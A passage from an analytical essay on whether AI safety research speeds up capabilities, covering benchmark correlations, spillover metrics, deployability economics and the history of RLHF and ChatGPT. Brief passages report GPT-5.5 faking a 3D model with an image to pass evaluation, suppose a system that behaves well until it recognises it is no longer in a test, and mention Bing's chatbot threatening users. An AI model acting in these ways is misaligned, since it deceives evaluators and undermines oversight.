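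The correlation also depends on which safety score is used, and a larger sample cannot settle that choice. In R-Judge, the share of harmless records that a model recognised had a correlation of 0.16 with MMLU, while a score that gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found an even wider gap among eight agents that operate phones, whose general capability had a correlation of 0.906 with one safety score and 0.239 with another. Neither figure is precise with only eight agents, but the choice of score could determine whether a reader sees phone safety as a by-product of capability.

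### What safety benchmarks have in common

The correlation is easiest to interpret when a safety benchmark measures the property in its name. Desai and colleagues tested this with 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They set aside eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores on them hardly differed and four because small differences in answer format distorted the scores.

One of their clearest results concerns BBQ, the test of social bias. For each suspect benchmark, they took the average strength of its correlations with benchmarks of another concept and subtracted the average for those of its own. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is because BBQ's questions also test reasoning. In one, a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model has to say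 which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly, so better reasoning would raise the score even if the bias remained.

The way a benchmark is marked also matters. Some benchmarks have fixed answers that a program can check, while others need a language model as a judge. When Desai and colleagues divided benchmarks into these two groups, a shared marking method predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did. All 12 benchmarks in the capabilities score of Ren and colleagues have checkable answers, as do TruthfulQA and ETHICS. The shared marking method may therefore explain some of the high correlation for those two safety tests. It can't explain every high correlation, because MT-Bench also had one and is marked by a language model.

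Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe eight safety benchmarks. Their factor analysis used the 134 models with scores on all eight. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models, two explained 69 per cent, and three explained 77 per cent.

The first of the three factors, refusal strictness, includes HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests and had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A method that makes a model refuse more of everything would improve its scores on the first two tests and worsen its score on OR-Bench-Hard. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.01 with the second factor, truthfulness, and 0.65 with the third, contextual harm.

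The analysis shows that a single correlation between "safety" and capability would average over properties that can vary independently or in opposite directions, so a researcher would have to calculate a separate correlation for each of the three factors. It doesn't show how those factors relate to capability, because it included no capability benchmarks.

### The with-and-without test

Researchers can test how a method affects capability by applying it to one model and comparing that model with a copy that lacks it. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended measuring both how much a method advances its safety goal and how it affects signs of general capability, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

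The copy without the method should have the same amount of ordinary additional training. Otherwise the comparison also captures the effects of training for longer. Both copies then take the safety benchmark and a broad set of capability benchmarks. Let ΔS be the difference in safety and ΔC the difference in capability, each measured in standard deviations across a reference group of models. The differential progress is

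differential progress = ΔS − β · ΔC

where β is the safety gain that normally accompanies a capability gain of one standard deviation. Researchers can estimate β by fitting a straight line through the safety and capability scores of the reference models. When both scores are in standard deviations, β equals the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them.

Suppose ΔS = 0.8, ΔC = 0.1 and β = 0.7. We would expect the capability gain alone to add 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.07 to the safety score, so the differential progress is 0.8 − 0.07 = 0.73. The direct capability spillover is ΔC, or 0.1. The table compares this method with two others on the same hypothetical benchmark.

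| Method | ΔS | ΔC, the direct spillover | Expected safety gain, 0.7 · ΔC | Differential progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.21 | 1.01 |

All three methods raise the safety score equally, on a benchmark that Ren and colleagues would class as highly correlated. The correlation cannot distinguish between the methods, although method B has ten times the spillover of method A. Method C has the highest differential progress only because it makes the model less capable, so a study should always report ΔC alongside differential progress.

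The estimate of β is open to the same objections as any correlation across models, but an error in β has little effect on the result when ΔC is small. If β were anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, the result would be between 0.71 and 0.76 for method A, but between −0.10 and 0.40 for method B. The test is therefore most dependable for methods with little direct spillover.

Published comparisons show that safety training can improve safety without improving capability. In one comparison in *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason raised its score for harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4. Further safety training could restore safety, but training on the SafeChain dataset lowered scores on three reasoning benchmarks, so the direct spillover was negative. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that fine-tuning for safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than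 growth in capability would predict, which corresponds to a positive value of ΔS − β · ΔC.

The test still depends on the quality of its benchmarks. On R-Judge, a model that labelled every record "unsafe" would get a main score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. A method that produced this behaviour could show a large ΔS without making the model any better at recognising danger.

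Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a different error when they compared models before and after fine-tuning. They trained four models on five harmless datasets, with four settings for each combination, and asked them 1,840 questions designed to draw out unsafe answers. Some models trained on multiple-choice science questions began to answer everything, including requests for dangerous advice, with a single letter. Llama Guard, the automatic judge, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so it counted a lost ability to answer properly as a loss of safety.

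The result also depended on the timing of the measurement. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two rounds of training and less common later, so a researcher who stopped early could reach a different conclusion from one who finished. Researchers would catch most of these errors by checking that the answers still make sense, using more than one judge and testing at several points in training.

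Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep to comparisons on a fixed model, but they acknowledge that doing so is common in anomaly detection. A funder could make the comparison a condition of a grant, so that it would depend less on researchers' goodwill.

The main omission is how an idea is used later. The calibration method imagined earlier might have a ΔC of zero on the model it was first applied to, even if another team later used the method to select training data for a much stronger model. A tool that only inspects a model would also have a ΔC of zero, because it doesn't change the model. Researchers could catch some of this reuse by repeating the test years later on systems that had adopted the idea, removing only that component each time. They would need the developers' cooperation and would still miss ideas whose origin nobody remembered.

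### Using the correlation as a leakage rate

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the correlation a much more ambitious role. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm that their activity does to others. In Kapelko's proposal, an intermediary helps AI companies share computing power and data, charges a fee on each deal because the deal speeds up AI development, and spends the money on alignment research. Some of that research may advance capability, so the model divides the money in two:

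growth in the rate of safety learning = α · (1 − ρ) · F

rate of capability growth = μ₀ + κ · ρ · F

Here F is the flow of money, α and κ are the effects of each unit of money on safety and capability, and μ₀ is the rate of capability growth without it. The correlation between the funded work and the capabilities score, as Ren and colleagues define it, is ρ. The model restricts ρ to values between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.3, 30 per cent of the money spills over into capability.

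Kapelko then derives a critical value of ρ. Let A be the product of the effect of α, the time for safety research before deployment, and the distance capability still has to go. Let B be κ multiplied by the amount of safety learning still needed. The critical value is A / (A + B), which is 0.75 if A is three times B and 0.5 if they are equal. If ρ is above this value, no amount of money allows safety research to reach its target before the leading company is ready to deploy, because the leaked part of each additional dollar does more harm than the rest does good.

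In a stricter version of the model, very large amounts of funding backfire at any leakage above zero. Doubling the funding then cuts the time needed for safety by about 29 per cent, but cuts the time until deployment by nearly half. Kapelko concludes that controlling ρ is the only reliable method, and proposes funding only projects whose measured ρ is below a fixed limit.

The conclusion about leakage is reasonable within the model, but the capabilities correlation is not a leakage rate. Ren and colleagues calculate it for a benchmark from the scores of many finished models. A grant proposal has no such scores, and even a completed project may produce one model or none. Kapelko doesn't explain how to calculate a correlation for a project. The obvious substitute is the correlation of the benchmark that the project aims to improve, but the leakage rate would then depend on the choice of metric.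 A team using temperature scaling would have a rate of 95.5 per cent if it reported its results as a Brier score and 20.1 per cent if it reported the RMS calibration error, so applicants would quickly learn to report the RMS calibration error.

A correlation measures how consistently two rankings agree, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that 80 cents of each dollar go to capability. Unlike a share of money, it can also be negative. With the biosecurity test's −0.875, the first equation would assign a project 187.5 per cent of its budget, and the second would imply that the project slows capability down. Limiting ρ to values between 0 and 1 avoids these results but does not explain what a negative value should mean. The equations also assume that whatever goes to capability is lost to safety, although a single discovery can advance both.

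The proposed limit would give erratic results because the correlation depends on the sample of models. If the limit were 0.40, a project to improve how well models recognize harmless records in R-Judge would have failed when the correlation was calculated across nine models, but passed when it was calculated across 20.

Kapelko argues that a weak filter would at worst reproduce the way funders already allocate money. That is true only if projects with low measured correlations produce no more spillover than average. If they produce more, as the hypothetical calibration method might, funders using the filter would shift money towards projects with more spillover.

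The critical value could still be useful with an input closer to what the equations require, such as Gan's spillover coefficient. This is the capability progress from a unit of safety compute relative to that from a unit of capability compute. Gan assumed its value, but a laboratory could begin to estimate it by running with-and-without tests on a random sample of its safety projects and comparing their capability gains per unit of compute with those from its capability projects. The estimate would cover only direct effects, so it would probably be too low for research whose ideas spread widely.

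## Gains in commercial deployability

The with-and-without test would miss spillover that comes through sales, when safety work brings a developer more customers and the revenue later pays for a more capable model. Measuring this effect requires tracking deployability, the range of uses in which people can use a model profitably and at acceptable risk. That range depends on how often the model fails, how predictable its failures are, and how much damage each failure does.

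### When a model is worth using

Suppose a company earns $10 when a model does a task well and loses $200 when the model botches it. If the model fails with probability p, the expected profit per task is

10·(1 − p) − 200·p = 10 − 210·p

The company profits from using the model only if the failure rate, p, is below 10/210, or about 4.8 per cent. It loses $2.60 a task at a failure rate of 6 per cent and gains $1.60 at 4 per cent. Moving from 6 to 4 per cent raises the share of tasks done well only from 94 to 96 per cent, which would barely change a broad capability index, but it gives the company a reason to buy the model.

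The same improvement would not change many other decisions. If a botched task cost $20, the break-even failure rate would be 33 per cent and the company would already be using the model. If it cost $2,000, the break-even rate would be 0.5 per cent and the company still couldn't use it. The gain in deployability therefore depends on how many tasks have a break-even rate between the old failure rate and the new one, and on what those tasks are worth.

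A model can also become worth using without failing less often. If the company finds a way to undo half the damage, so that a failure costs $100, a model with a 6 per cent failure rate earns $3.40 a task. It also helps if the company can predict which tasks the model is likely to fail. Suppose the model fails on 60 of 1,000 tasks but flags 100 tasks as doubtful, including 40 of the failures. If the company skips the flagged tasks, it gets 880 successes and 20 failures, and earns $4,800 instead of losing $2,600, even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

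The cost of a failure is hard to estimate because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, most failures by AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. For example, if 99 out of 100 failures cost $100 each and one costs $10,100, the average is $200. A company that tried a model with a 6 per cent failure rate on 500 tasks would have a 74 per cent chance of never seeing a $10,100 failure. If it saw none, it would expect to earn $3.40 a task but would lose an average of $2.60.

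### Reliability and capability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from success rate. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant problems and 26 simulated customer-service requests. They ran each model on every task five times, and also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

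Their measure of consistency is (2s − 1)², averaged over tasks, where s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1. So does one that fails all five, because a company can learn not to give it that task. An agent that succeeds in three of the five scores only 0.04.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service requests and barely on the general problems, while accuracy rose faster. Calibration improved and the models broke fewer rules, but consistency changed little. Greater capability may explain part of the improvement, because the overall reliability score includes the Brier score, which improves when a model gets more answers right. The study is good evidence that capability does not automatically bring reliability. It did not test whether safety research makes models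 more reliable, and it predates today's leading models.

Companies already have other ways of coping with unreliable models. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38 per cent, and compliance for 17 per cent. In 68 per cent of the systems, an agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Some teams let agents read data but not change it, or test every change in an isolated copy of the system. These restrictions give up some capability to make failures rarer or less harmful.

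A more capable model can be less deployable for a while. Some of the teams kept an old model running because its replacement broke their workflows, and *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports the same problem among people who build software-engineering agents. Both studies sampled people who had built agents, so they provide little evidence about uses that companies considered and rejected.

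The value of a safety technique depends on what a company would do without it. If a clerk who checks the model's work already keeps the failure rate below 4.8 per cent, the technique saves the clerk's wages but does not make a new use possible.

### Preference rates

The cheapest way to estimate deployability is to show people two models' answers and record which they prefer. For example, Anthropic reports that its scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from its Mythos models to those from its Opus models about 80 per cent of the time, without knowing which model wrote each one. Such comparisons capture qualities that an exam would miss, such as whether an idea seems worth pursuing.

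But a preference rate is relative, so a model could win 80 per cent of comparisons and still produce nothing that anyone would use. Anthropic's scientists took several of the hypotheses forward to experiments, which is better evidence of usefulness than the 80 per cent win rate. People who choose between answers also rarely face the consequences of a mistake, and their ratings partly follow general capability, as the correlations for Chatbot Arena showed.

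Preferences can also diverge from stated requirements. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports results on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Claude Opus 5.5 met 61.2 per cent of the marking criteria and Claude Fable 5.1 met 61.5 per cent, but Opus 5.5's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, was 131 points higher.

Better data would show which answers customers accept, edit or discard in their own work. AI companies and their business customers have this data, but Pan and colleagues note that they usually keep deployment data private.

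### The share of real jobs done acceptably

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reflects a customer's decision more closely because it counts the jobs an AI agent completes to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the original brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

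| Results published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's product page and the July figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. Research on overseeing AI systems could plausibly improve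 such a critic, which would raise the automation rate without changing the underlying model.

A rate of 41.3 per cent may be enough for some commercial uses. Suppose a finished project is worth $200, and each attempt costs $70, including a person's time to check the result. If the person catches every bad result, using the agent is profitable when the automation rate exceeds 35 per cent. On average, using Fable 5.2 would make $12.60 per attempt, while using GPT-6 Astra would lose $28.40.

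That calculation depends on how the work is checked. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators had accepted only 6.25 per cent. The human evaluators had therefore rejected at least 65 per cent of the projects the judge accepted. In one case, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it, which could be discovered only by opening the 3D file.

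Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure they call autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each. If two projects each cost $200 when a person does them, and an agent completes one for $50 but fails on the other, the total cost falls from $400 to $250, so autoflation is 37.5 per cent. But a buyer who doesn't know in advance which project will fail also pays $50 for the failed attempt, which reduces the saving to 25 per cent. The measure therefore leaves out predictability, one of the main things that safety research might improve.

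The index excludes work that involves talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait for results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on the index rise, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

To estimate spillover, researchers would have to run the index on the same model with and without a safety technique. With 240 projects and a rate near 21 per cent, the margin of error on a single score is about 5 percentage points either way. A gain of 2 points would be hard to detect, even if comparing results on the same projects reduced the error somewhat. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train on them. Outside researchers would therefore need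 the two organizations' cooperation, as well as money for human evaluators.

### Prices and adoption

Sales and adoption figures reflect what people do with AI, but many things besides safety affect them, including price. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. A cheaper model is worth using for more tasks even if it fails just as often. Fable 5.2 is also more capable, so a rise in its sales could be due to lower price, greater capability, better safety, or something else.

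The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 comes closer to isolating the effect of safety work. In April, Anthropic had restricted an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because of the risk of misuse. It then developed classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with these classifiers, and released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards to selected users as Mythos 5. More than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the classifiers. The safeguards made the public version slightly less capable but let Anthropic sell the model to far more people.

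Even here, the revenue from Fable 5 would overstate the effect. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and some customers would otherwise have paid for Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Anthropic might also have accepted weaker safeguards if better ones had not been ready. Anthropic has the sales records that could help separate these effects.

Public statistics on adoption are broader but cruder. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18 per cent of American firms, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment, used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. TechInformed reports that the share of firms had reached just over 21 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of firms in France used generative AI in early 2026.

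The French figure leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees, which use AI less, and includes firms that were only experimenting, so it does not show that AI is three times as deployable in France. The wording of the American survey has also changed. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A researcher who ignored the change could mistake its effect for a jump in adoption.

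How deeply firms use AI is probably more informative than whether they use it. In the euro area, about 70 per cent of firms used AI in 2025 but only 7 per cent used it significantly, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Among American firms that used AI, 57 per cent did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66 per cent used it only to assist with tasks. If models became more reliable, firms would probably hand over more work without checking it. Surveys could track this by asking how often a person reviews the output.

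### What stops firms from using AI

The most direct way to find out whether reliability limits deployment is to ask firms what obstacles they face. In the Banque de France survey that Genre and Parpais analysed, 24 per cent of firms that used AI cited uncertainty about the reliability of its output, compared with 16 per cent of those that did not. Non-users most often cited a lack of use cases (49 per cent). This suggests that more reliable models would at first increase use among existing customers more than they would attract new ones.

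Other surveys of non-users had similar results. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting and investing in AI*, found that 30 per cent of non-users in the euro area thought AI was not useful to them, while about 20 per cent cited incompatible systems and a similar share cited missing skills. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that in the state, which closely follows the American average, 63 per cent of businesses with no plans to use AI considered it irrelevant to their work, 22 per cent were worried about privacy or security, and 7 per cent were worried about cost.

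These answers may understate the importance of reliability. A firm that would never trust an AI agent with its accounts may say that it has no use for one. Firms that have tried AI know more about its failures, but they also found it good enough to keep using.

Percentages from different reports can be impossible to compare. Euronews (2026) puts the share of EU businesses held back by unclear legal consequences at 7.51 per cent, while the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI) puts it at 53.61 per cent. Both use Eurostat data for 2025, but the higher figure counts only firms that had considered using AI. Quoting only one of these figures could make legal uncertainty look trivial or decisive.

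Central banks and statistical offices are well placed to improve the surveys because they hold the individual answers. They ask firms which obstacles exist, but not how much more they would spend if an obstacle shrank. It would be better to describe a task, state a failure rate and ask whether the firm would use the model, varying the rate across firms. The answers would show how many uses become worthwhile when the failure rate falls from 6 per cent to 4 per cent.

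### From revenue to capability

Greater deployability becomes capability spillover only if the money it brings in pays for capability research that would not otherwise have happened. The investment that followed ChatGPT is the usual example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 while revenue at leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates. Revenue may have attracted investment, but investment may also have produced better models that earned more.

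If safety work raises a developer's revenue by 10 per cent, the resulting acceleration depends on how much compute the developer adds to training. The table converts three possibilities into months with the formula used earlier, 12 · ln(g) / ln(r), assuming effective compute grows fourfold a year.

| What happens to the extra revenue | Increase in training compute | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Most goes to running costs and other spending | 2% | 5 days |
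| Training compute grows in line with revenue | 10% | 25 days |
| Investors expect more growth and add their own money | 30% | 69 days |

All the inputs are illustrative, and the true effect could lie outside this range. If chips are scarce, extra money may raise their price instead of buying many more of them. Serving new customers also requires compute. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only about two weeks and to restore it once the company had enough capacity. In such a shortage, a more deployable product could temporarily take compute away from research.

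Some of the revenue would otherwise have gone to competitors, who then have less to invest. Spending would accelerate the field only if it were new to the industry or moved to a company that invests a larger share of it in capability.

Ferrando and colleagues describe a "reinforcing cycle" among the businesses that use AI. Non-users planned to put 4 per cent of their total investment into AI over the following year, while significant users planned to put in 20 per cent. But firms that expect a lot from AI would both use it more and plan to spend more on it, so this difference does not show that use causes investment. The figures also cover customers' planned spending, and AI developers receive only part of that.

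### The argument that deployability does harm

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI argue that safety research can make the world more dangerous by making risky systems deployable. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers hold back a system if its failures would make it unprofitable or if they fear for their own safety.
2. Safety research can remove enough of the danger for developers to go ahead.
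3. Developers accept more risk than is good for society, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.
4. After the research, the remaining risk is low enough for the developer but still too high for society.

The research can therefore cause a deployment whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, even though the system is safer than before.

The release of Fable 5 supports the first two premises, since Anthropic held back a model of that class until it had better safeguards. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* likewise presents better alignment as a reason for users to delegate tasks with more confidence. The third premise follows from how the threshold is calculated. If strangers bear $150 of the $200 loss from a botched task, the company counts only $50, and its break-even failure rate rises from 4.8 to 16.7 per cent. Liability law and regulation can shift some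 of that loss back to the company, but no company could compensate everyone for a global catastrophe.

The fourth premise is the most contested. If small failures and catastrophes have the same causes, a technique that reduces one should reduce the other. But a system might behave well until it becomes more capable or recognises that it is no longer in a test. Work that removed only the everyday failures would give people false confidence. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a version of this danger. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goals, and that companies could use good reliability scores to justify deploying it too early.

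Defenders of safety research reply that safer deployment is the purpose of the work. People benefit from systems they can trust, and a developer under competitive pressure may release a system whether or not it is safe. Whether the research does good or harm then depends on how likely deployment would have been without it:

total risk = probability of deployment × probability of catastrophe if deployed

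Suppose research cuts the probability that a deployed system causes a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but raises the probability of deployment to 90 per cent. The total risk is then 0.72 per cent. If the probability of deployment would otherwise have been 30 per cent, the total risk would have been 0.6 per cent, so the research increased it. At 50 per cent, the total risk would have been 1 per cent, so the research reduced it. The research reduces total risk only if the probability of deployment would otherwise have been above 36 per cent. This invented example leaves out the benefits of deployment, which would favour the research.

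The argument is therefore strongest against work that fixes visible failures in a system nobody would otherwise release. It is weak when several companies are about to release similar systems anyway. It does not apply to research that reveals hidden dangers, since the findings can persuade a developer to delay release.

### Public benefit and competitive advantage

The price of a model determines how a gain in deployability is split between the developer and its customers. In the threshold example, suppose the company gains $1.60 a task before paying for the model. If only one developer has the safety technique, it can charge $1.50 and leave the company 10 cents. If every developer has it, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model, and the company keeps most of the gain. Measured by developer revenue, the effect would be large in the first case and small in the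 second, although the technique is equally useful in both.

Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was producing $172 billion a year in American consumer surplus, the difference between what users would pay and what they do pay. No one has estimated how much of that comes from safety work, and the figure does not subtract harm to people other than the users.

A state deciding what to share may welcome some gains in a rival's ability to deploy AI but not others. A safeguard that stops the rival's chatbots from helping terrorists protects people in both countries. A method that lets agents run factories or supply lines without supervision also prevents accidents, but it could strengthen the rival's economy and perhaps its armed forces. The size of that advantage depends on what limits the rival's deployment. A reliability method could help a great deal if the rival's companies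 have capable models that customers don't trust, but it would change little at first if they lack the chips to serve more customers. To estimate the advantage, a government would need to know how often the rival's systems fail in actual use, which the rival's companies have little reason to disclose.

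## Three cases: human feedback, interpretability and adversarial training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback hardly raised language models' scores on the standard benchmarks of its day, but it made the models much easier to sell. Its capability spillover would therefore be almost zero in a with-and-without test on those benchmarks but large on the deployability measure. The best-documented spillover from interpretability came through another team's design, so it would not show up in a test of the original research. Adversarial training usually makes a model more robust but less accurate, so its direct spillover is negative.

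### Human feedback and InstructGPT

Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, gives its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had written about the idea in 2015, when he expected that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions and train it to favour the highly rated ones. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive. He wanted to show that the method worked so that researchers could turn to its deeper problems, such as how to evaluate work that people can't easily judge.

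The first project, in 2017, used human feedback to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. An early attempt with language models looked too weak to scale up, but a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed a language-model version in 2019. Some of the team's members later applied the technique to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps:

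1. About 40 contractors, called labellers, wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This supervised training used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The labellers ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
3. The first model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

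A reward model of this kind gives each answer a score, r, such that

probability that a labeller prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win 73 per cent of the time. The third step trains the model to maximise r minus a penalty that grows as its answers drift from those of the supervised model. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

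Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Its advantage was smaller but still substantial against the realistic alternatives, at 71 per cent against a GPT-3 that had been shown examples of how to follow instructions and 73 per cent against a model with only the supervised training. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the compute used for GPT-3.

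InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should come only from the supplied text. But it did worse on several public benchmarks, including two for reading comprehension and one for translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they recovered most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step.

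If general capability means scores on those benchmarks, the direct spillover was about zero or slightly negative. But the benchmarks left out most of what customers did with the model. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of their use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 per cent. A broader capability index would probably have shown a gain, some of it from better access to abilities GPT-3 already had.

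Davidson and colleagues converted the results into compute. Judged by labellers' preferences, supervised training helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and reinforcement learning then helped more than making it another 130 times larger. They therefore put the combined compute-equivalent gain above 3,900. The gain was above 130 on TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests, and zero on many other benchmarks. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the gain on labellers' preferences equals at least six years of growth, and the gain on TruthfulQA and summarisation equals at least three and a half.

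Six years is not a credible estimate of how far human feedback advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues point out that the training optimised the same preferences used to measure it, and that a compute-equivalent gain can be high simply because extra compute doesn't help with the task. The second problem seems to affect TruthfulQA. Ouyang and colleagues report that the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on it than a GPT-3 model of the same size. If it still beat the largest GPT-3, that is probably because GPT-3 became less truthful as it grew, as other models of that generation did. A technique that slightly lowered a small model's score could therefore appear equivalent to a 130-fold increase in compute.

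The capabilities correlation yields yet another result, since people's ratings of chatbots closely follow general capability. A funder who screened projects by correlation would have classed human feedback as capability research, even though its measured effect on standard benchmarks was near zero. The funder might still have been right to worry, given what happened when OpenAI turned the technique into a consumer product.

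### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Christiano published his defence of human feedback two months later. He argued that the technique was "just not that important to the bottom line", since imitating good answers worked nearly as well. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT affected AI as much as about $10 billion of added investment in capability research would have, and he attributed at least half of that effect to human feedback.

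The estimates of acceleration that came out of the discussion answer different questions.

| Who | What would have been different | How much later powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | He had not worked on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | Total investment in AI had been 2 to 5 per cent lower | 1 to 2 weeks, or less than a week if the drop lasted one year |
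| Christiano | OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT had not drawn in money and intensified competition | 8 to 16 weeks |

Human feedback would account for at least 4 to 8 weeks on Habryka's own figures. He and Christiano were both guessing, and Christiano called his first figure a wild guess.

#### Would supervised training have been enough?

Christiano thought a model trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, its easy access and the public's ignorance of how far language models had come. He also saw only a modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning. A participant who used both regularly agreed that the larger improvement had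 come with text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better.

This comparison can't show what would have happened without human feedback, because both models depended on people's ratings. The supervised training of text-davinci-002 used answers that human reviewers had rated highly. The comparison therefore tests reinforcement learning against a simpler use of similar information, and OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models.

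The rate of bad answers may also be a better thing to compare than average quality. Habryka argued that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because they said offensive or controversial things, and that human feedback gave developers finer control over this. One participant suggested that the two kinds of training produce good answers of similar quality but differ more in how often they produce bad ones. If so, a small difference in ratings could still determine whether a company is willing to release a product, as in the earlier example of the 4.8 per cent failure rate.

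Habryka's example of the next best technology was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which appeared in February 2023 and soon became notorious for threatening and insulting users. He called it "economically unviable". But the claim that Microsoft had not used reinforcement learning from human feedback was an outsider's guess. Another participant thought that Microsoft had simply trained the model badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. The chatbot could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find.

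Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations, and it kept the product running. This suggests that restrictions could partly substitute for better training, though they would make the chatbot somewhat less useful. Bing is therefore good evidence that a badly behaved chatbot can embarrass a large company, but weak evidence about what well-executed supervised training could have achieved.

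#### Who else would have done it?

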